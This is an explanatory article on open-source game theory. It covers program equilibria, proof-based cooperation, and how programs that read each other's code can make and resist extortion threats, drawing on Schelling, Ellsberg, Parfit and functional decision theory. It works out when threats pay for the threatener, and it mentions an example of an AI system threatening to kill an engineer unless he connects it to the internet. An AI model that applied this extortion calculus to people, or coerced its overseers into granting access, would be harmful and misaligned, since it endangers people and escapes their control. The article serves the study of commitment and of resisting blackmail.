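# Threatening and threat-resistant programs in open-source games

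## Games played by programs that read each other's code

Open-source game theory studies games in which computer programs act for the players and can read each other's code before choosing what to do. A person who is threatened has to guess whether the threat is a bluff. A program has less to guess, because it can check whether the other program's code contains an instruction to punish refusal. A player who wants a concession (the threatener) can therefore submit a program that visibly punishes anyone who refuses. The player who faces the demand (the target) can submit a program that visibly refuses to concede, or that concedes only under certain conditions. Readable code helps both players, and it isn't obvious which it helps more.

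*Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) gave open-source game theory its name and applies it to institutions as well as software, since one company can read another's bylaws much as one program can read another's source code. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "program" for any commitment device whose workings the other players can inspect, such as an AI model's weights or a government's constitution. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), Caspar Oesterheld, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University who has written several of the main papers, suggested that a government's rule against negotiating with terrorists is in some sense part of the country's source code.

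### The base game and the program game

A program game is built on an ordinary game, called the base game, which specifies the players, their available actions, and each player's payoff for every combination of actions. In the program game, each player's only move is to submit a program. Each program takes the other's code as input and outputs a base game action or a probability distribution over actions. The players then receive the base game's payoffs for those actions. If player 1 submits program A and player 2 submits program B, player 1 receives u₁(A(B), B(A)), where A(B) is the action A outputs after reading B, and u₁ is player 1's payoff function in the base game.

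A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning a pair of programs such that neither player would gain by submitting a different one while the other player's program stays the same. Tennenholtz (2004) introduced the term in *Program Equilibrium*. He built on John von Neumann's idea from the 1940s that a program is both a list of instructions a computer can execute and a file that programs, including itself, can read and compare with other files.

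The Prisoner's Dilemma shows what the second use makes possible. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) uses a version in which both receive 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the cooperator 0. Each player receives 1 more by defecting, whatever the other does, so two players who simply pick actions end up with 1 each.

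Suppose both players submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. The texts match, so both programs cooperate and each player receives 3. If one player submits a different program instead, the texts no longer match, so the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium, even though mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the base game. Mutual defection also remains an equilibrium, because if both players submit programs that always defect, neither can get more than 1 by changing programs.

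Preston McAfee described this copy-matching program in 1984, twenty years before Tennenholtz, and J. V. Howard and Ariel Rubinstein each published it in the years between. The program needs its own text to make the comparison. Many authors supply the text as an extra input, but McAfee and Rubinstein also discussed quines, which are programs that reproduce their own code.

### Why mutual reading can loop, and three remedies

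The copy-matching program never runs the program it reads. A more natural approach is to run the other program with one's own code as input and copy the action it outputs. This works well against a program that always cooperates or always defects. But if both players submit a program that does this, program A runs program B, which runs A, and so on, and neither ever outputs an action. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) call this an infinite regress in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*.

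A program game therefore needs some rule about programs that never stop. Duclaux and colleagues admit only "mutually halting" sets of programs, in which every program terminates on reading every other. Another option is to assign a default action to a program that runs forever. Fortnow (2008), in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation Time*, multiplies the owner's payoff by δᵗ if the program takes t steps, for some δ slightly below 1, and the owner of a program that never answers receives nothing. Most researchers, though, look for programs that can respond to each other and still stop, and they have settled on three ways of writing them.

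The oldest method is to compare the programs' text. Tennenholtz restricts players to a programming language without loops, so every program halts, but the language still has the comparisons and if-then-else statements needed to check whether two programs match. The method is fragile. If one player writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and the other writes "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate", the programs defect against each other even though the two rules mean the same thing. A stray space or comment would have the same effect. A player can instead write a program that accepts any text on a list, but the player then has to work out in advance whom to trust, because the program does none of that reasoning. The method relies on the players agreeing on a text beforehand, which a threatener and a target have less reason to do than two players who want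 to cooperate.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) makes simulation workable by adding a random chance of stopping. With a small probability ε, the program cooperates without looking at the other code. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. Two such programs simulate each other in nested runs until one run draws the ε chance and cooperates. Each run above it copies that answer, so both programs cooperate. On average, (1 − ε)/ε simulations precede the stop, or 19 when ε is 0.05. ε can't be too large, because it is also the probability of cooperating with a defector. If the opponent cooperates with probability q, the random-stopping program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)q, and with the payoffs above the opponent expects 1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)q. This rises with q as long as ε is below 2/3, so full cooperation is then the best reply. The method requires no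 understanding of the other code, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) points out is useful when that code is a large neural network. Its simple form does not extend to three or more players, because each run would have to simulate at least two others and the number of runs would explode.

A program can reason about the other program instead of running it, by searching for proofs of bounded length. It looks through every possible proof of up to k characters for one that shows that the other program will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates; otherwise it defects. The search always ends, and as long as the proof system proves only truths, the program never cooperates with a defector. For large enough k, two of these programs cooperate with each other. This is surprising because each program seems to need the other's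 cooperation to be settled first, so one would expect both searches to fail and both programs to defect. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen face the question, himself included, got it wrong at first.

Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this. If a proof system can prove that "if statement P is provable, then P is true", then it can prove P itself. Let P be the statement that both programs cooperate. Each program's code makes it cooperate if it finds a proof of P. The proof system can check this by inspecting the code, so it can prove that P is true if P is provable, and by Löb's theorem it can prove P. Löb's original theorem puts no limit on the length of proofs, and a program that had to search through all proofs might never stop. Critch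 proved a version for proofs of bounded length, so the argument applies to programs that finish.

The result depends on which statement the program tries to prove. Critch and colleagues also examine a program that cooperates unless it finds a proof that the other will defect. By the same logic, two copies of this program find the proof and defect, even though it looks more generous than the first program. Searching for a proof by working through all strings in alphabetical order takes time exponential in the proof's length, but Critch and colleagues note that a program could try the known proof first and finish almost at once.

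Oesterheld's 2022 note shows that a simulating program that stops at random also cooperates with a proof-searching program in the Prisoner's Dilemma, while the copy-matching program defects against both. Two players who have never talked can therefore cooperate using quite different code, provided neither program requires an exact copy of itself.

### A base game with a threat in it

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, and readable code helps them cooperate. Extortion requires a different base game, in which a threatener demands a concession from a target. The target moves first and either concedes, which transfers 4 from the target to the threatener, or refuses. The threatener then either punishes, which reduces the target's payoff by 10 and the threatener's by 2, or does nothing. In the program game, both programs read each other before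 the target moves. The threatener's program must specify a response to each of the target's moves, so without randomisation it has four possible plans. The table gives the threatener's payoff first and the target's second.

| Threatener's plan | Target concedes | Target refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Never punish | (4, −4) | (0, 0) |
| Punish only a refusal | (4, −4) | (−2, −10) |
| Punish only a concession | (2, −14) | (0, 0) |
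| Always punish | (2, −14) | (−2, −10) |

Suppose first that there are no programs and the players decide as they go. Punishing gives the threatener −2 instead of 0 if the target has refused, and 2 instead of 4 if the target has conceded, so the threatener does better by doing nothing in both cases. A target who works this out expects no punishment and refuses, because refusing gives the target 0 and conceding gives −4. The threat is empty, and the outcome is (0, 0).

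If the threatener plans to punish only a refusal and the target concedes, neither gains by changing strategy. The target would fall from −4 to −10 by refusing, and the threatener already gets 4 and avoids the loss from carrying out a punishment. The pair of strategies is therefore a Nash equilibrium of the base game. But the threatener has no way to commit to punishing, and would abandon the plan if the target refused. For this reason, game theorists usually discard such equilibria in games where players move in turn and keep only the "subgame perfect" ones, in which every player's plan would still be worth following at every point the game could reach.

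A threatener can make its threat credible by committing to it, which means fixing its later action in advance so that it will follow through even if it would by then prefer not to. Submitting a program does this as long as its owner cannot change it after the other side has read it. If the threatener's program punishes every refusal, and the target's program chooses its best reply to that code, the target loses 10 by refusing and 4 by conceding. The target therefore concedes, and the payoffs are (4, −4). The actions and payoffs of the base game are unchanged, but the threatener has given up the option of backing down.

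A threat, as used here, is a commitment to do something that harms both oneself and the target unless the target concedes. Someone who would gain by harming the target anyway needs no commitment to be believed, and is giving something closer to a warning. A promise is a commitment to benefit the other player at a loss to oneself if that player does as asked. The copy-matching program in the Prisoner's Dilemma therefore makes a promise, not a threat. It cooperates only with a copy of itself, which lowers its owner's payoff by 1 and raises the other player's by 3, and its owner would prefer to defect against everyone else anyway. In the threat game, the threatener must also assure the target that conceding will prevent the punishment, but this requires no sacrifice, because punishing a target that has conceded would lower the threatener's payoff by 2 and gain it nothing.

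A player's minmax payoff is the lowest payoff the other player can force on them when they respond as well as possible. To calculate it, one finds the player's best payoff against each strategy the other might use, then takes the lowest of those payoffs. In the Prisoner's Dilemma it is 1 for each player, because the best reply to a defector is to defect. Tennenholtz calls it the "threat point", though the term does not imply that anyone makes a demand.

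In the threat game, the target's minmax payoff is −10 and the threatener's is 0. The threatener can hurt the target most by punishing whatever the target does, in which case the target's best reply is to refuse and get −10. Punishing only refusal is milder, because the target can then concede and lose just 4. The target can hurt the threatener most by refusing, but the threatener can always do nothing and get 0. Tennenholtz proved that a program equilibrium can produce any payoffs that the players' strategies in the base game can produce, as long as each player gets at least their minmax payoff. Successful extortion, at (4, −4), and unpunished refusal, at (0, 0), both meet this condition.

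## How a program threatens with a chance of punishment

The threatener's choice of program partly determines whether the threat game ends in extortion or in an unpunished refusal. Instead of punishing every refusal, the program can use a random number to punish with probability p. Here p is 0.5 unless stated otherwise. The program can apply its rule to every target, or only to targets whose code shows that the threat would work.

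### Committed and selective threateners

A committed threatener punishes every refusal with probability p, whatever the target's code says.

```
COMMITTED (target_code):
    wait for the target's move
    if the target concedes:
        do nothing
    if the target refuses:
        draw a random number r between 0 and 1
        if r is less than p: punish
        otherwise: do nothing
```

The program receives the target's code but does not use it or make any predictions. If the target concedes, the program stops without drawing a random number. If the target refuses, the program draws one and punishes with probability p. With p = 0.5, punishment reduces the target's payoff after a refusal by an average of 0.5 × 10 = 5 and the threatener's by 0.5 × 2 = 1.

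Suppose the target's owner wrote its program to find p in the threatener's code and choose the move with the smaller expected loss. The program compares an expected loss of 5 from refusing with a certain loss of 4 from conceding, and concedes. If the target's code always refuses, the threat can't work, as anyone who read that code would know. The committed threatener still runs through the same steps, and the expected payoffs are (−1, −5).

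A selective threatener does look. It punishes a refusal only if the target's code shows that the target would concede to this very program.

```
SELECTIVE (target_code):
    predict what target_code does on reading SELECTIVE
    wait for the target's move
    if the target concedes, or the prediction was "refuse":
        do nothing
    otherwise:
        draw a random number r between 0 and 1
        if r is less than p: punish
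        otherwise: do nothing
```

If the target's code always refuses, the program predicts this and does nothing when the target refuses, so the payoffs are (0, 0). If the target's code always concedes, the program predicts a concession and gets 4. The program's owner risks almost nothing, because the program draws a random number only when a target refuses after its code indicated that it would concede, perhaps because of a fault.

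Prediction is the difficult step, because two programs that predict by running each other's code would never stop. They can avoid this loop by searching for proofs about each other instead. Suppose the selective threatener switches on its threat if it finds a proof that the target will concede, and the target concedes if it finds a proof that the threat is on. By Löb's theorem, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, both searches succeed if they cover long enough proofs. The target then concedes and its owner loses 4, even though the threatener would not have threatened a target that always refuses.

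| Threatener's program | Target concedes if it can confirm a sufficient threat | Target always refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Committed | (4, −4) | (−1, −5) |
| Selective | (4, −4) | (0, 0) |

In the table, the selective program never does worse than the committed one, and it does better against a refuser, where the committed program's owner loses 1 on average. But only the committed program gives the person who writes the target's program a reason to make it concede. If she knows she faces a selective threatener, she loses 4 by submitting code that concedes and nothing by submitting code that refuses. Against a committed threatener, she loses 4 by conceding and 5 on average by refusing.

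### The smallest sufficient probability

Suppose a program demands d and punishes refusal with probability p, and the punishment does harm h to the target. The target loses d if it concedes and ph on average if it refuses, so it does better by conceding if p is greater than d/h. In the running example, d is 4 and h is 10, so this threshold is 0.4. At exactly 0.4 the target loses the same amount on average either way, so a target that refuses when indifferent concedes only if p is higher. At 0.3 the target loses only 3 on average by refusing, so the threat fails even though the punishment would hurt the target two and a half times as much as conceding. The payoffs are utilities, so they already reflect any dislike of risk.

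The same threshold appears in nuclear strategy. In *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, Ellsberg (1960) asked how likely Soviet leaders would have to consider an American first strike before they preferred to strike first themselves. He called this probability the "critical risk". It equals the loss from striking first, compared with no war, divided by the loss from being struck first, compared with no war. Waiting could lead to the best outcome or the worst, while striking first guarantees one in between. The target in the threat game faces the same kind of choice. Refusing yields either 0 or −10, and conceding guarantees −4, so the target's critical risk is 4/10. Ellsberg wanted the Soviet critical risk to be high, so that a false alarm would not lead them to strike. A high critical risk also protects a target in the threat game. If it is 0.9, the target can ignore a threat that carries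 a 0.5 chance of punishment.

The economist Thomas Schelling derived the threshold for threats directly in *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling 1980, first published in 1960). He scales the target's payoffs so that complying is worth 0, defying without punishment is worth 1, and defying with punishment is worth −X. The threat works if the probability of punishment is above 1/(1 + X). In the running example, the target gains 4 by defying unpunished instead of conceding, and punishment leaves it 6 worse off than conceding, so X is 6/4 = 1.5 and the threshold is again 0.4.

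Schelling also explained why people find such threats hard to make. Someone who says "I may punish you" can still decide whether to do it, and the target can guess what they will decide if punishing would hurt them too. His remedy was the "threat that leaves something to chance", in which the threatener does not control the final decision. He imagined a black box containing a roulette wheel, with a known chance each day of provoking total war. Nobody could stop it, and it would keep running until the Soviet Union complied. Governments had only cruder methods, such as a limited war that might get out of hand, and neither side could say how great the risk was. A committed threatener is much closer to the box, because the chance of punishment, p, is a number in its code. The threatener must be unable to influence the random draw, and the target must be unable to predict it. Otherwise, both will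 know for certain what follows a refusal.

Schelling's box spins repeatedly, so the target faces the chance of punishment again each time it holds out. Suppose a program draws once per round until the target concedes, punishes with probability 0.01 on each draw, and ends the game once it has punished. A target that concedes now loses 4. If it holds out for one more draw and then concedes, it loses 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 4 = 4.06 on average, and if it never concedes, it is eventually punished and loses 10. A 1 per cent chance per draw is therefore enough to make conceding now the target's best choice, provided it gains nothing from delay.

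Schelling pointed out that a large chance of punishment per round can defeat its own purpose, because the risk starts before the target has time to comply. If one draw happens before the target can respond, the threatener's expected payoff is 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 2 = 3.94 with a 1 per cent chance of punishment, but 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.2 with a 70 per cent chance.

### What failed threats cost

A threatener who is sure that the target will concede has no reason to randomise a single threat. The program collects 4 whether p is 0.5 or 1, because it never has to punish. Schelling notes that someone who promises more than necessary has to deliver the excess when the promise works, whereas "a threat is costly when it fails". A person who would have preferred tear gas but has only a grenade loses nothing by threatening to use it, as long as the victim complies.

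But the owner of a committed threatener has to submit it without knowing which target it will meet. Let s be the share of targets that concede, and c the cost of punishing. Each conceding target brings in d, and each refusing target costs pc on average, so the threatener expects

s × d − (1 − s) × pc.

The threat breaks even when the share of targets that concede is s = pc/(d + pc). Lowering p reduces the expected loss from each refusal, so a smaller share of targets has to concede.

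| Punishment probability | Target's expected loss from refusing | Threatener's expected loss per refusal | Break-even share of conceding targets | Threatener's expected payoff if 30% concede |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2 | 1/3 | −0.20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | 1/6 | 0.64 |

A threatener that expects three in ten targets to concede would lose on average by threatening certain punishment, but would gain by threatening to punish with probability 0.5. Schelling showed this by deriving an upper limit on p, the probability that the threatener punishes a target that refuses. If a threat fails with probability P, and punishing loses the threatener Y times what it gains from a concession, p must be below (1 − P)/(PY) for the threatener to gain on average. With P at 0.7 and Y at 0.5, the limit is about 0.86. If Y stays at 0.5 and fewer than one target in six concedes,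 the limit falls below 0.4, which is too low for the threat to work.

Randomising also lets a threatener scale down a large punishment. A 50 per cent chance of a punishment that lowers the players' payoffs by 10 and 2 has the same expected effect as a certain punishment half the size. A threatener that could impose the smaller punishment directly would not need to randomise.

Schelling acknowledged that the case for a low p assumes the same share of targets will concede whatever p is. He compared this to a world with two kinds of burglar, one who steals for money and is deterred by a known risk of arrest, and one who steals for fun and is deterred by nothing. Suppose instead that the harm from punishment is spread evenly across targets from 0 to 20. At p = 0.5, the 60 per cent of targets who would lose more than 8 concede, and the threatener expects 0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 1 = 2. At p = 1, the 80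 per cent who would lose more than 4 concede, and the threatener expects 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 2 = 2.8. Both programs punish one target in five, but the harsher program collects from more of the others. Even if all targets are identical, the threatener has some reason to set p above 0.4, because at 0.4 a small overestimate of the harm makes every threat fail, while at 0.5 the threat works on any target that would lose more than 8.

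Programs can also punish by mistake. Schelling's example is a guard dog that bites some innocent visitors, and bites more of them the readier it is to bite trespassers. Suppose the threatener's program mistakes one concession in ten for a refusal, and then punishes with probability p, as it would for a real refusal. A target that concedes may now be punished anyway, so the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44. Above that threshold, raising p now lowers the threatener's expected payoff even if every target concedes, from 3.9 at p = 0.5 to 3.8 at p = 1.

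### What readable code adds

*The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, a 1959 lecture (Ellsberg 1968), gives four ways to make a costly threat plausible: binding oneself irrevocably, putting up a forfeit, leaving the victim unsure what would be rational, and appearing or actually being irrational. Submitting a program is a way of binding oneself. Readable code also makes some of the other methods useless. A threatener can't feign irrationality, because its code shows what it will do. It also can't exaggerate the chance of punishment. If the program announces a probability of 0.5 but its code punishes with probability 0.3, a target that reads the code expects to lose 3 by refusing, and refuses.

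*Threats Without Binding Commitment* (Shavell and Spier, 2002) studies a threatener who can carry out a threat only once and can't commit to punishing after a refusal or to holding back after a payment. If carrying out the threat would leave the threatener worse off, the threatener extracts no money, just as in the threat game without programs. Lowering p alone doesn't help. At p = 0.5, a threatener who is free to choose still prefers not to draw the number, because drawing it lowers its payoff by 1 on average and a concession is no longer possible. The code matters because it removes this choice.

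When carrying out a threat would benefit the threatener, the victim readily believes the threat but doubts that paying will prevent it. Shavell and Spier found that if the game has a fixed number of periods, the victim pays nothing and the threatener carries out the threat. If the game has no fixed end, the victim may make a stream of payments, because the prospect of further payments gives the threatener a reason to hold back. A program can solve this problem too, since its code can make it do nothing after a concession. But it controls only the game for which its owner submitted it, and the owner can return later with another program and another demand.

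Repeated small risks of war can also substitute for a binding program. In *A Theory of Brinkmanship, Conflicts, and Commitments*, Schwarz and Sonin (2004) replied to Shavell and Spier by letting an aggressor take visible actions that each carry a small chance of war, such as firing over the other side's head. Although neither country in their model can commit to anything and war harms both, the aggressor can extract continuing payments, and in some equilibria everything the victim would give to avoid war. Each risky act that does not end in war shows the victim that the aggressor is willing to take such risks. If the aggressor can impose harm only a limited number of times, the victim pays nothing. A committed threatener does not need to take repeated risks, because the target can read p before anything has happened.

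Reputation can serve the same purpose if there is an audience. The essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* describes an extortionist with twenty targets who may want one of them to resist, because punishing that one makes the other nineteen comply. With the payoffs of the running example, the extortionist would give up 2 to protect demands worth up to 76. A threatener that uses code avoids even this loss.

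However, readable code prevents only some of the failures on Schelling's list. The target can read that the threat is real, so the threat can no longer fail merely because the target doesn't believe it. It can still fail if the target cannot comply, if the threatener's owner has misjudged the target's payoffs, or if the target is a program that refuses regardless of the threat. The committed threatener's own code gives it no way to back down.

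### When a threat is worth making

A threatener is better placed when the demand is small relative to the harm, which lowers the threshold d/h, and when it loses little by punishing relative to its gain, which lowers the break-even share pc/(d + pc). Tobias Baumann's essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives similar conditions in words. On its account, extortion works well when the threatener can gain much more than it can lose, when the target has little to gain by holding out compared with what it could lose, and when punishment hurts the target far more than the threatener.

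In Baumann's example, Alice and Bob have $10,000 each. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money at a cost of $500 to herself, and she demands $1,000. Bob's critical risk is 1,000/10,000, so a 10 per cent chance that she presses the button is enough to make conceding cheaper for him than refusing. At that probability, each refusal costs Alice $50 on average, and she breaks even if about one target in 21 concedes. If she were certain to press the button, she would need one in three. The demand is twice the cost of punishing both for Alice and for the threatener in the running example, but Alice needs far fewer concessions because the damage she threatens is so large compared with her demand.

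Bob might also have a button, which destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. Baumann notes that if Bob is certain to press it in response to Alice pressing hers, the situation is the same as if her button cost her $2,500 and Bob $11,000. Bob's critical risk falls to 1/11, which makes him slightly easier to threaten, but Alice loses much more money when a threat fails. If she threatens certain punishment, the share of targets that must concede for her to break even rises from 33 per cent to 71 per cent. At the lowest sufficient probability of punishment, it rises from about 5 per cent to 19 per cent. A counterthreat therefore protects Bob mainly by discouraging Alice from threatening him, and it works only if she believes he will use it.

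The target may also lose more by conceding than the threatener gains. Baumann argues that giving in encourages others to make threats, which helps explain why many people feel strongly that they should refuse. Suppose that by conceding in the running example, the target loses the usual 4 plus another 3 to later demands from other people. The threatener still gains only 4, but p must now exceed 0.7. If the target would lose more than 6 to later demands, conceding is worse than certain punishment, so no value of p is high enough. This is one reason for a government to refuse ransom demands even when it values a hostage's life at far more than the ransom. Carrying out a threat could help or hurt the threatener's own reputation, because it makes the next threat more believable but also drives away people who might otherwise have traded with the threatener.

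Threats also depend on whether the players can do what the formulas assume. Commitment is harder when punishment would come long after the dispute is over. In one of Baumann's examples, an AI system demands that an engineer connect it to the internet, and threatens to kill him if he refuses and it later takes over the world by other means. By then it would have no reason to kill him, so he has grounds to doubt the threat. The threatener must also be able to verify compliance, because a threat is worth less if the target can pretend to concede and quietly undo the concession.

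If many threateners make demands at once, the target may be unable to concede to all of them, and the more it would have to give up, the more reason it has to refuse everyone. Baumann tentatively concludes that such "threat auctions" work badly for the threateners, though they make it more likely that somebody carries out a threat. Threatening ten people with a loss of $1,000 each, instead of one person with a loss of $10,000, could help either side. If the ten can coordinate, they can retaliate together against a threatener who has less to gain from each of them; otherwise, the threatener can deal with them one at a time.

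Baumann also asks how common it is never to give in, and notes that threats are pointless if everyone in a population refuses. The break-even formula shows that threats can fail to benefit the threatener even when some targets give in. With the payoffs of the running example, a committed threatener has a negative expected payoff at any sufficient punishment probability once more than five targets in six refuse.

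## Programs that refuse to concede

The simplest way for a target to resist a threat is to submit a program that refuses without reading anything.

```
REFUSER (threatener_code):
    refuse
```

A selective threatener leaves this unconditional refuser alone, but against a committed threatener with p = 0.5, the refuser's owner loses 1 more on average than by conceding. A discerning target is meant to avoid that extra loss by conceding only to programs that would punish even an unconditional refuser, and only if they would do so often enough to make refusing worse than conceding.

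```
DISCERNING (threatener_code):
    find q, the probability that threatener_code
        punishes REFUSER for refusing
    if 10 × q is greater than 4: concede
    otherwise: refuse
```

### How the test works

The discerning target can find q by running the threatener's code on REFUSER's text instead of its own. The committed threatener ignores the text, draws its random number and stops. The selective threatener can run REFUSER, which refuses at once, so q is 0.

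This test can't loop forever, because the chain of simulations ends at a program that doesn't simulate any other. The same is true when a selective threatener tries to predict the discerning target. SELECTIVE runs DISCERNING, which runs SELECTIVE on REFUSER, which runs REFUSER, and the chain stops there. The simulation returns "refuse", so the selective threatener does nothing.

The discerning target's test works only if the threatener's program halts when it reads REFUSER. If its owner wrote it to run forever on that input, the test would hang, so the target needs a time limit. Refusing when time runs out is safe against a program that never halts, because it never punishes, but not against a slow program, which may still punish.

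A single run is also not enough, because it shows only whether one random draw ended in punishment. The discerning target has to find p in the code or estimate it from many runs. If it makes 100 runs and concedes when more than 40 end in punishment, it will misjudge a threatener with p = 0.5 about 3 per cent of the time. A threatener with p = 0.41 would be much harder to classify.

Unless a threatener can detect that it is in a simulation, it must behave the same way in the test as in a real meeting with an unconditional refuser, because it receives exactly the same text in both. To collect 4 from discerning targets, its owner therefore has to submit code that really does punish refusers, and accept the loss when she meets one.

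Testing an opponent against a fixed program has a precedent in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent will cooperate with it and will defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second condition makes PrudentBot defect against programs that cooperate with everyone, since it can safely exploit them. Oesterheld relaxed this condition to require only that the opponent defect against DefectBot with high probability, because a simulating program that stops at random sometimes cooperates with DefectBot. The discerning target's threshold of 0.4 allows for randomness in the same way.

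### Retro Blackmail

Both of these programs follow a fixed rule. A more sophisticated program might choose its own response to a threat, and then the outcome depends on how it evaluates its options. Causal decision theory, the standard academic account, ranks actions by what they would cause and holds fixed everything they can't affect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argue in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* that this makes an agent easy to blackmail once somebody has its source code.

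In one example, an AI system has made a fortune on the stock market. A researcher who has the system's code, and can predict its behaviour perfectly from it, has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. The virus stays inactive for a day after release, and can be stopped only if the system pays the researcher $100 million. The researcher releases it only if confident that the system will pay. The researcher is a selective threatener with a punishment probability of 1. Being selective makes sense because a researcher who released the virus against every target would need more than 60 per cent of them to pay to make a profit overall.

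A causal decision theorist pays, because once the virus is out, paying loses $100 million, refusing loses $150 million, and nothing the agent does can undo the release. The researcher can foresee this from the agent's code, and so releases the virus. If the code had led to a refusal, the researcher would not have released it and the agent would have lost nothing.

Under causal decision theory, an agent that expects someone to steal its code should rewrite itself first, so that the thief reads code that refuses. Soares and Fallenstein's Retro Blackmail problem removes this remedy, because a researcher already has a copy of the agent's original code. The agent can then rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release a virus, but the researcher knows this and uses the original code to predict whether the agent will do so.

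An agent that would take the chance to rewrite itself is safe. But a causal decision theorist reasons that the prediction depends on the copy, which it can no longer change. If the copy leads the researcher to expect a refusal, there will be no virus and rewriting gains nothing. If the copy leads the researcher to expect payment, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and a rewritten agent will lose $150 million instead of $100 million. Since rewriting can only hurt, the agent leaves itself unchanged. The researcher follows the same reasoning, releases the virus and collects the money. Soares and Fallenstein note that such an agent might even pay $49 million to stop someone from rewriting it.

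Offering the agent the chance earlier doesn't help. The researcher predicts from the *original* code, so the same reasoning applies at any time after the agent starts running, including before the theft.

Soares and Fallenstein think two changes are needed. One is for the agent to choose a policy, which assigns an action to everything it might observe, instead of choosing an action after the observation. The policy "if the virus is released, pay" leads to a release and a loss of $100 million, while "if the virus is released, refuse" leads to neither. This is enough to protect an agent whose current code the researcher reads. It isn't enough in Retro Blackmail, because an agent that compares policies but treats the researcher's copy as fixed will still pay.

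The other change is for the agent to treat its decision as the output of an algorithm, and to assume that if the output were different, it would be different everywhere the algorithm runs. If the agent decides to rewrite itself, so does the copy in the researcher's prediction. The agent therefore rewrites itself, and the researcher leaves it alone. Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, from 2009, combines the two changes. Nobody has yet found a satisfactory way to reason about an algorithm giving an output that it does not give.

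*Functional Decision Theory* (2017), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, develops the same approach and extends it to blackmailers who sometimes predict wrongly. Suppose the researcher predicts correctly with probability a, and releases the virus only after predicting payment. An agent that pays loses $100a million on average, and one that refuses loses $150(1 − a) million, so refusing is better if a is above 0.6. At 90 per cent accuracy, the average losses are $90 million for the agent that pays and $15 million for the one that refuses.

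In a program game, the owner can get most of this protection without a new decision theory. She chooses her program before anyone reads it, so her choice causally affects what the threatener's program does. Soares and Fallenstein point out that causal decision theory recommends building agents that refuse blackmail, even though it recommends paying once the blackmail has happened. The problem returns if the program makes its own decision after submission, or if the threatener predicted the owner's choice of program before she made it.

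### Refusing once the threat is real

In *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1984) had already separated whether to become someone who refuses from whether to refuse. He imagined people who are transparent, meaning that they can't deceive each other. Among them, a "threat-fulfiller", who always carries out threats, could enslave everyone else by threatening mutual destruction. The best defence is to become a "threat-ignorer", because a threat-fulfiller has nothing to gain by threatening someone who will visibly ignore the threat.

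In Parfit's story, two people share a desert island. One becomes a threat-fulfiller with a bomb and forces the other to work for him. The slave then becomes a threat-ignorer, which ends his slavery. Later, the threat-fulfiller forgets that the other man ignores threats, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. The threat-ignorer refuses, and both die. Parfit thought it was rational for the slave to acquire the disposition to ignore threats but irrational to act on it, since refusing was disastrous for him and better for no one.

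*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) returns to another of Parfit's examples, based on Schelling. A robber threatens to start killing a man's children unless he unlocks his safe. Even if the man complies, the robber may kill the whole family to avoid being caught. The man takes a drug that makes him very irrational for a while. The robber can see that threats no longer work on the man and that he is in no state to call the police, so the robber has less reason to kill anyone. In effect, the man has replaced himself with an unconditional refuser, and the robber can see that he has. This works because the robber only wants the money. If the robber had bound himself to shoot whatever happened, the drug would have made things worse.

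Parfit was arguing against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that is in the agent's interests to have. Parfit replied by supposing that the robber saw the man take the drug and already knows what it does. The man then burns his own manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Being drugged is still useful to him, but burning the manuscripts achieves nothing, and Parfit found it hard to believe that doing so could be rational.

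By then Gauthier had softened his position. He allowed people to drop a disposition once they knew it had failed to make their lives go better, so the man on the island could hand over the coconut. But a program can't use this exception. If its code refuses until it meets a real threat and then concedes, any threatener can read in advance that it will concede.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, objects to Yudkowsky and Soares on similar grounds. In his example, you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and a blackmailer will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer is extremely reliable, though not infallible, at predicting who will pay, and you are certain that you will never be in this position again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. He argues that it is irrelevant that people who refuse are seldom blackmailed,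 because you are already being blackmailed.

The policy argument for refusing is weaker here than it looks. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million and the blackmailer errs equally often in both directions, refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong less than about once in a million cases. At 99 per cent accuracy, someone who refuses loses $10,000 on average to save less than a dollar, so someone choosing the best policy would also pay. Schwarz's objection still applies if the blackmailer is reliable enough, but then someone who refuses and is blackmailed anyway is extraordinarily unlucky.

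One commenter on Schwarz's post replied that if the blackmailer predicts perfectly, a person who would refuse never gets blackmailed, so the case where refusing goes badly is impossible. Schwarz answered that he had meant fallible predictors. He accepted that purely selfish followers of functional decision theory often do better on average across a population. But he preferred to judge theories by their results across a wide range of situations, however those situations came about, and by that measure causal decision theory usually does better. He conceded that he couldn't prove his measure was the right one.

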